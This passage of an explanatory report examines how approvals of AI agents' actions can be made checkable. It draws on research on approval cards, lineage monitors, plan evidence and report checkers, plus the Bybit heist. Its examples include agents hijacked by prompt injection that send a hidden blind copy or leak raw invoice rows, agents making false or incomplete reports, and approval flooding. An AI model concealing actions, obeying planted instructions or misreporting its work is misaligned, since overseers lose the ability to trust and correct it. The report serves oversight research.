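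A highlighted "select all" button did lead students to agree to more purposes, and it made them worse at remembering what they had agreed to. When the researchers reminded them, they regretted their choice more often than students without the button. A website can therefore list every purpose separately and still get consent to all of them with one click. The sample was too small to rule out a modest benefit from separate purposes, and regret in a study may not match what people would feel about a website they use every day.

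Poor compliance makes it harder to judge the law by its results. Nouwens and colleagues also examined 680 popular UK websites that used one of five common banner systems. Only 11.8% met three minimal conditions: consent required an action, refusing was as easy as accepting, and no box was ticked in advance. Much of what people dislike about banners may come from designs the law already prohibits.

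### Asking less often

Even well-designed banners take time. Someone who visits 20 new sites a week and faces three choices on each must make 60 decisions, most of them about companies she has never heard of. The Board warns in its guidelines that "click fatigue" leads people to stop reading the questions.

In November 2025, the European Commission proposed changing the cookie rules as part of the Digital Omnibus, a wider revision of digital law. Websites would no longer need consent for some low-risk uses, such as counting their own visitors in aggregate. When they still needed consent, they would have to let people refuse with a single click, and could not ask again about the same purpose for at least six months after a refusal. The proposal becomes law only if the European Parliament and the member states' governments agree on a text.

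The Commission also wants to let people set their choices once, for example in a browser, which would pass them on to every site. Websites would have to respect those choices, except for media companies, which depend heavily on advertising. This would save the most clicks, but one setting for the whole web bundles together decisions about very different sites. A person who would let her local newspaper track what she reads, but not a betting site, would need a browser that let her set a different choice for each.

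## Making the description checkable

People rely on the description beside each choice, however many choices they are given. The choir secretary might have approved the deletion even if her software had asked about every step separately, because the agent could have labelled it "tidy up the old service". She needs a description she can check without relying on the agent.

### What Bybit's signers saw and signed

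The cryptocurrency exchange Bybit kept some of its ether, the currency of the Ethereum network, in a *cold wallet*, where the keys needed to move the money stay offline. On 21 February 2025 it had scheduled a routine transfer to a *hot wallet*, which is connected to the internet. Several people, including the chief executive, Ben Zhou, had to sign every such transfer, according to the think tank CSIS in *The ByBit Heist and the Future of U.S. Crypto Regulation*.

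The signers believed they were approving one transfer between Bybit's own wallets. The request showed the correct address and seemed to come from their usual wallet software. "However, the signing message was to change the smart contract logic", Zhou said in remarks quoted by Benzinga. A *smart contract* is a program stored on the network, and this one controlled the cold wallet. The change they signed gave thieves control of that wallet, and the thieves took cryptocurrency worth more than $1.5 billion, according to Bybit (2025).

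Requiring several signatures protects against one careless or dishonest signer, but it did not help here because all the signers trusted the same false display. The hardware device that held their keys gave them a second source of information, but Communications of the ACM reports that they signed without checking the full details on it.

### Five requirements

A checkable approval request has to meet five requirements, each of which prevents a different failure. The table applies them to the choir's move to a cheaper email service.

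| Requirement | Failure it prevents | In the choir's case |
|---|---|---|
| Record the action independently of the agent | The agent leaves out or misreports a step | The harness records the tool call that deletes the old account |
| Show the exact action | A vague label hides what will happen | The secretary sees "delete account", not "tidy up" |
| State the combined effect | Steps that look harmless alone do harm together | She learns that the choir will lose its only record of 90 people who wanted no more emails |
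| Link each claim to evidence | The statement of the effect is wrong | She can open the old account's settings and see the 90 names |
| Execute only what she approved | The action changes after she approves it | The harness refuses to delete any other account |

The harness can meet the first two requirements by copying the pending tool call into the request. *Approve What, Exactly?* (Kodathala, Pollishetty and Cargill, 2026) tested what this achieves. In one example, a user asks an agent to email a report to their boss. An attacker has taken over the agent, which adds a blind copy to another address and truthfully describes everything except the copy. Fifteen language models acting as approvers read the agent's description, and all approved. When they read a card that trusted software had produced from the tool call, all 15 refused.

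The card raised the share of all attacks that these automated approvers caught from 30% to 98%. They also refused 16% of harmless requests that resembled attacks, mostly because of a flaw in the test materials. No human approvers were tested, and people may not read a card as closely as a language model does.

### When a permitted action completes a forbidden workflow

An exact description of one action may still hide the harm. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which a user asks an agent to reconcile supplier invoices and send an outside auditor "summary totals only". The agent reads a vendor note containing planted instructions and copies the raw invoice rows into `report.csv`. It then asks permission to send `report.csv` to the auditor.

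The user has allowed the agent to send files, the auditor is an approved recipient, and the file name is unremarkable. The request breaks the user's rule only because of what the agent put in the file several steps earlier. Hossain and colleagues call this a *cumulative violation*, which a reviewer can recognise only by relating the action to earlier events. A reviewer can recognise a *local violation*, such as sending money to a forbidden recipient, from the action alone.

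To expose cumulative violations, their software keeps a record of where each file came from. When the agent writes a new file *z′* after reading inputs *z₁* to *zₖ*, the new file inherits the origins of them all:

L(*z′*) ⊇ L(*z₁*) ∪ … ∪ L(*zₖ*)

Here L is a file's *lineage*, the set of sources it descends from. If the agent reads the invoice rows and a list of phone numbers before writing `report.csv`, the record lists both as sources, even if the agent copied from only one. This rule avoids losing track of sensitive data, but it can make harmless files look suspicious.

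Lineage alone can't settle the invoice case, because a file of totals is also derived from the raw rows. The monitor therefore has to check how the agent made the file against the user's restriction. It returns "allowed", "violation" or, if the record is incomplete, "unknown".

The approval screen, which Hossain and colleagues call the Cumulative Consent Ledger, quotes the user's restriction and shows the file's history beside the exact pending transfer. Above the buttons, it states the combined effect, beginning "The attachment was built from raw invoice rows". The user can open the two recorded events that support this statement. The screen does not display the monitor's verdict, so the user must judge whether the transfer violates the restriction.

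### An experiment with four approval screens

To test this design, Hossain and colleagues recruited 80 unpaid volunteers through social media and divided them equally among four screens. Each person approved or refused 12 requests, six of which broke the user's stated rules, for a total of 960 decisions.

| What the screen showed | Unsafe requests approved | Legitimate requests refused | Median time per decision |
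|---|---|---|---|
| A short description of the action | 55.0% | 8.3% | 16.3 seconds |
| The same, plus the exact details of the tool call | 43.3% | 10.0% | 23.4 seconds |
| The same, plus the user's rules and a log of all events in time order | 32.5% | 12.5% | 38.6 seconds |
| The same facts, organised around the combined effect | 24.2% | 14.2% | 33.2 seconds |

Most of the improvement came from giving people more information. Only the last two rows test whether stating the combined effect helps, since those screens contained identical facts. After statistical adjustment, people who saw the effect approved 7.9 percentage points fewer unsafe requests than people who saw the log, but the 95% interval runs from 19.7 points fewer to 3.8 points more, so the true difference could be zero. The researchers did not preregister their analysis (publicly commit to it before seeing the results), and they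 describe it as exploratory.

Stating the effect in one sentence did not help people catch violations that depended on a chain of steps. People approved seven of 30 such requests with either screen. A sentence about the final file may be too short to explain how data passed through three other files first.

Half of the requests in the experiment were unsafe, far more than most users would see. If only one request in 200 were unsafe and people otherwise behaved as they did in the study, showing the last screen instead of the short description would stop about 1.5 more unsafe actions per 1,000 requests. It would also lead people to refuse about 58 more legitimate requests and spend an extra 4.7 hours deciding. That could be worthwhile for payments, but not for every file an agent opens. Habituation could reduce the benefit further.

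### How often the monitor found violations

The volunteers saw statements that the researchers knew to be correct, but in real use the monitor would first have to find each violation. Hossain and colleagues tested the monitor on 120 scripted violations and 120 matching legitimate actions. It identified 107 of the violations (89.2%), missed seven and returned "unknown" for six. It raised false alarms about five of the legitimate actions and returned "unknown" for two.

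Cumulative violations were harder to find. The monitor caught 38 of 40 local violations and 69 of 80 cumulative ones. It would have caught only 48 of those 80 without the lineage record, and only 16 without any memory of earlier steps. It caught 51 when the researchers removed part of the event record.

The monitor can also block actions without asking anyone. In tests with two small language models, blocking every action it classed as a violation or as unknown cut the number of runs with an unauthorised action from 52 to six out of 120 for one model, and from 58 to seven for the other. Each model also completed four fewer legitimate tasks out of 120. When the event record was incomplete, the monitor blocked many harmless actions it could not classify, and only 77% of legitimate tasks succeeded.

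Hossain and colleagues suggest sending the unknown cases to a person, with a note of what evidence is missing. That would save the user's attention for cases the software can't decide, though they have not tested whether people decide those cases well.

### Tying approval to the action

Even an accurate description is useless if the software then does something else. European payment rules address this problem for bank customers. The code a customer enters to confirm an online payment must be specific to the amount and the payee, the customer must see both, and changing either invalidates the code.

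Many agent systems lack an equivalent. Kodathala and colleagues examined ten programs that run agents. In four of the eight they could test, other code or a stored record could change the action after the user had approved it.

In their own design, a separate computer that the agent can't reach converts the tool call into a standard description and draws the approval card from it. The user's phone then signs a *digest*, a short code computed from the description that changes if any detail changes. The separate computer then runs only the stored version of the action. Each approval expires and works only once. The researchers used a proof-checking program to show that, under three stated assumptions, nobody can reuse an approval or apply it to a different action.

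The same method could narrow the "always allow" button. A user could sign a permission that fixes every detail except those she deliberately leaves open. For example, she might allow up to five payments of at most $50 each to one supplier before the end of the month. The agent would then have to ask again before making a sixth payment or paying a different supplier.

An approved action can also become wrong because circumstances change. *Beyond Approved Actions* (2026) gives the example of a user who approves an invoice payment. The company then blocks the vendor, but the tool call is still exactly the one she approved. The paper's system therefore links each approval to the expected result and the current state of the records, and cancels the approval if either changes.

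### Plans that carry evidence

A plan is harder to check against the agent's later actions, because the agent presents it before writing the tool calls. Yet *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) cites research in which experienced developers treated an agent's plan as a "faithful proxy" for what it would do.

*WAYPOINT* (Felder, Cena and Chen, 2026) presents a plan format that makes the gap easier to see. The agent must list its assumptions and label each as something it found in the code, something a named source told it, something it will check later, or a guess. Each stage of the plan ends with conditions for success, such as a test that must pass. As the agent works, it attaches evidence to each condition that software can check and leaves the others for a person to judge.

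Sixteen developers each planned one new feature with Waypoint and another with the ordinary plan mode of Claude Code or Codex. Agents then carried out all 32 plans without further help. The researchers traced the requirements that developers had added during review and that the agents could be expected to implement.

| | Ordinary plan mode | Waypoint |
|---|---|---|
| Average time to review and revise the plan | 8.2 minutes | 18.0 minutes |
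| Developers' requests for tests or evidence | 6 | 20 |
| Developers' added requirements that the agent followed | 11 of 18 | 31 of 33 |
| Average time to carry out the plan | 15.0 minutes | 21.7 minutes |
| Average cost of carrying out the plan | $3.29 | $4.15 |

Ordinary tests would have missed the difference in the third row. All 32 results passed every test of the required features, including one in which the agent had stopped after the server code and skipped the planned web and mobile changes. A reader who compared that result with the plan would have seen the omission.

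The comparison doesn't show that evidence records made the agents more faithful, because Waypoint also changed how agents wrote plans, how developers commented on them and what instructions the agents followed afterwards. The added requirements differed too, and six of the seven that agents ignored under the ordinary plan mode concerned testing, final checks or working in small steps.

Developers felt more in control with Waypoint and were more willing to let the agent proceed. Fifteen of the 16 said it gave them a better understanding of what the agent would do, but they did not score significantly better on a short quiz. The study ended before they could see the evidence records, so it didn't test whether anyone would read them. The agent also attaches this evidence itself. A saved test result from the testing program would still be independent evidence, but the agent's explanation of why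 a condition holds would be another claim to check.

### Checking reports automatically

Software can also compare an agent's report with the record of its work. Yang and colleagues built such a checker, FaithDetector, after studying false claims that agents had made to developers. It uses a language model to pick out each claim in a report, search the earlier record for evidence, and check whether the evidence supports the claim.

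Researchers tested FaithDetector on 2,356 claims from 409 real reports that people had already checked. It found 87% of the false or unsupported claims, and 91% of its alarms were correct. The same language model, when simply asked to look for such claims, found 60%, and 79% of its alarms were correct. In one case, an agent reported a list with "infinite scroll", but the code required users to press a button to load more items. FaithDetector flagged the mismatch, which the simpler method missed.

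This kind of check works on what the agent wrote, so it can miss what the agent left out. Every sentence in the choir agent's summary was true, so FaithDetector would have had no false claim to flag. To catch the omission, a checker has to go through the action log and confirm that the summary mentions each important action. It would need a rule for which actions are important, which could cover deleting data, spending money and contacting outsiders.

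Report checking also happens after the agent has acted. The same method could check an approval request by comparing the agent's explanation with the pending tool call while the user can still refuse.

### Readable displays for digital wallets

Bybit's signers, like many users of AI agents, had to choose between a readable description and an exact but obscure one. *Clear Signing* (Bruikman, 2026) uses the term *blind signing* for approving a transaction that one cannot understand. It announces an Ethereum standard meant to end the practice, with the goal of "What You See Is What You Sign". Under the standard, anyone can write a template that translates a type of transaction into plain words. A public registry stores the templates, independent reviewers vouch for their accuracy, and each wallet maker chooses which reviewers to trust.

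A template works like a form with blanks, which the wallet fills in from the transaction itself. One kind of instruction might become "Send [amount] to [address]" and another "Replace the program that controls this wallet". Bybit's signers would have learned from the second message that they were not approving a transfer, but only if they had read it on a device outside the thieves' control.

Developers don't have to supply templates, so coverage will depend on how many choose to. Four Pillars, a research firm, points out that the standard doesn't guarantee safety. A user can read a correct description of where a payment is going and still not know that the address belongs to a thief.

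### Summaries that make people too confident

A clear summary can lead people to stop checking. Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026), in *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, ran three small studies of people reviewing an agent that searches the web, each with 12 employees of a large technology company. In the first, participants used the ordinary display, which lists every step the agent takes. They found it long and repetitive, and missed small errors that changed the result. On a task that required the price of annual aquarium passes for a family, 10 of the 12 final answers were wrong, most often because the agent had guessed a price it could not find.

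The second study compared three kinds of summary. People did worst with a flowchart of the agent's steps, recognising only 39% of wrong answers. Several said they had accepted a wrong answer because the process looked reasonable. People recognised 65% with a checklist of the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions, though the tasks differed between designs.

In the third study, the researchers combined the checklist with links to the relevant steps and screenshots. Participants who recognised a wrong answer took an average of 230 seconds to do so, instead of 271 with the ordinary display. Overall accuracy barely changed, with 37 of 48 judgements correct compared with 35. But when people accepted a wrong answer, their average confidence was 4.8 on a seven-point scale, up from 3.6 with the ordinary display. With so few participants, the size of that increase is very uncertain.

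The checklist may explain some of the false confidence because its green ticks followed the agent's own account. If the agent wrongly said it had met a requirement, the screen showed a tick. The design linked claims to evidence but did not record the actions independently. Hossain and colleagues' monitor avoids this problem by never using the agent's account, but its own mistakes could also cause false confidence.

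The possible loss is large enough to matter. Suppose the monitor finds 89.2% of violations, and reviewers approve 24.2% of those, as they did when they saw a correct statement of the effect. If they trusted the screen so much that they approved every violation the monitor failed to find, they would approve

0.892 × 24.2% + 10.8% ≈ 32%

of all violations. That is no better than the 32.5% for people who read the plain log. Hossain and colleagues recommend a study that shows reviewers deliberately wrong summaries to see whether they notice.

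### Evidence that nobody uses

Links to evidence protect only people who follow them or can rely on someone else to do so. Hardly any voters in Burnett and Kogan's survey opened the full text of a ballot measure. People who do check may check the wrong things. *Looks Fine to Me* (2026) followed 36 participants overseeing an agent's work. They ran tests and inspected results, but never produced the one piece of evidence that would have exposed a hidden defect. Their confidence stayed about the same across tasks, even though they found far more defects in some than in others.

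A screen could help by showing users which check matters. In the choir example, a link labelled "See the 90 people who opted out" would be more useful than a link to the complete log. The complete log is still useful because an expert or a second program can search it later, and an agent's developer can use it to correct behaviour that no individual user noticed.

Better descriptions also don't reduce the number of requests, and they don't help an approver who doesn't read them. Kodathala and colleagues simulated an attacker who floods an inattentive approver with requests. The attacker won approval 45% to 60% of the time, even with the researchers' trusted card and limits on how often the agent could ask. These figures depend on how the researchers modelled the approver.

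### Effects that nobody can see in advance

Software can record a tool call exactly without knowing what the call will do, and an expert reading a command has the same limit. For instance, an email to a colleague may end up with a competitor. A verdict of "unknown" at least lets the user see that the evidence is insufficient, which a confident prediction would hide.

Sometimes the user can learn more by letting the agent work on a copy first. If the choir's agent moved a copy of the mailing list to the new service, the secretary could check that the new list still had the 90 opt-outs before approving the deletion of the original. This doesn't work for actions that reach the outside world, such as a payment or a public post. For those, the software can limit the damage by capping the payment or delaying the action long enough for someone to cancel it.

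### The checking software as a new describer

The approver depends on the description given by whoever writes the software that draws the card, tracks the files or translates the transaction. At Bybit, the false display seemed to come from Safe, an outside company whose software the signers trusted. Even with Kodathala and colleagues' signed approvals, the phone signs a code that the user can't read, so she still relies on the web page that displays the card.

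A separate describer helps because it usually has less reason to mislead than the proposer does. An agent trained to finish tasks may gain from an approval, while a monitor gains nothing unless its maker also profits from fewer interruptions. A company that sells both the agent and the monitor may not be much more independent than the legislators who summarised their own ballot measures. Ethereum's registry deals with this by letting outsiders review each template, although most users will accept the reviewers their wallet maker chose.

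A describer with no stake in the outcome still has to choose what to show and how to word it. A payment card that shows only the amount and payee omits whether the payment will repeat every month. The second sentence of Hossain and colleagues' statement in the invoice case reads "The proposed send would transfer that artifact to the approved auditor". This is accurate, but the word "approved" may reassure a reader about a transfer she had forbidden. Another description of the same transfer is "This would send the auditor the full invoice rows, not just totals". Developers could test both versions on users, as Burnett and Kogan did with ballot wording.
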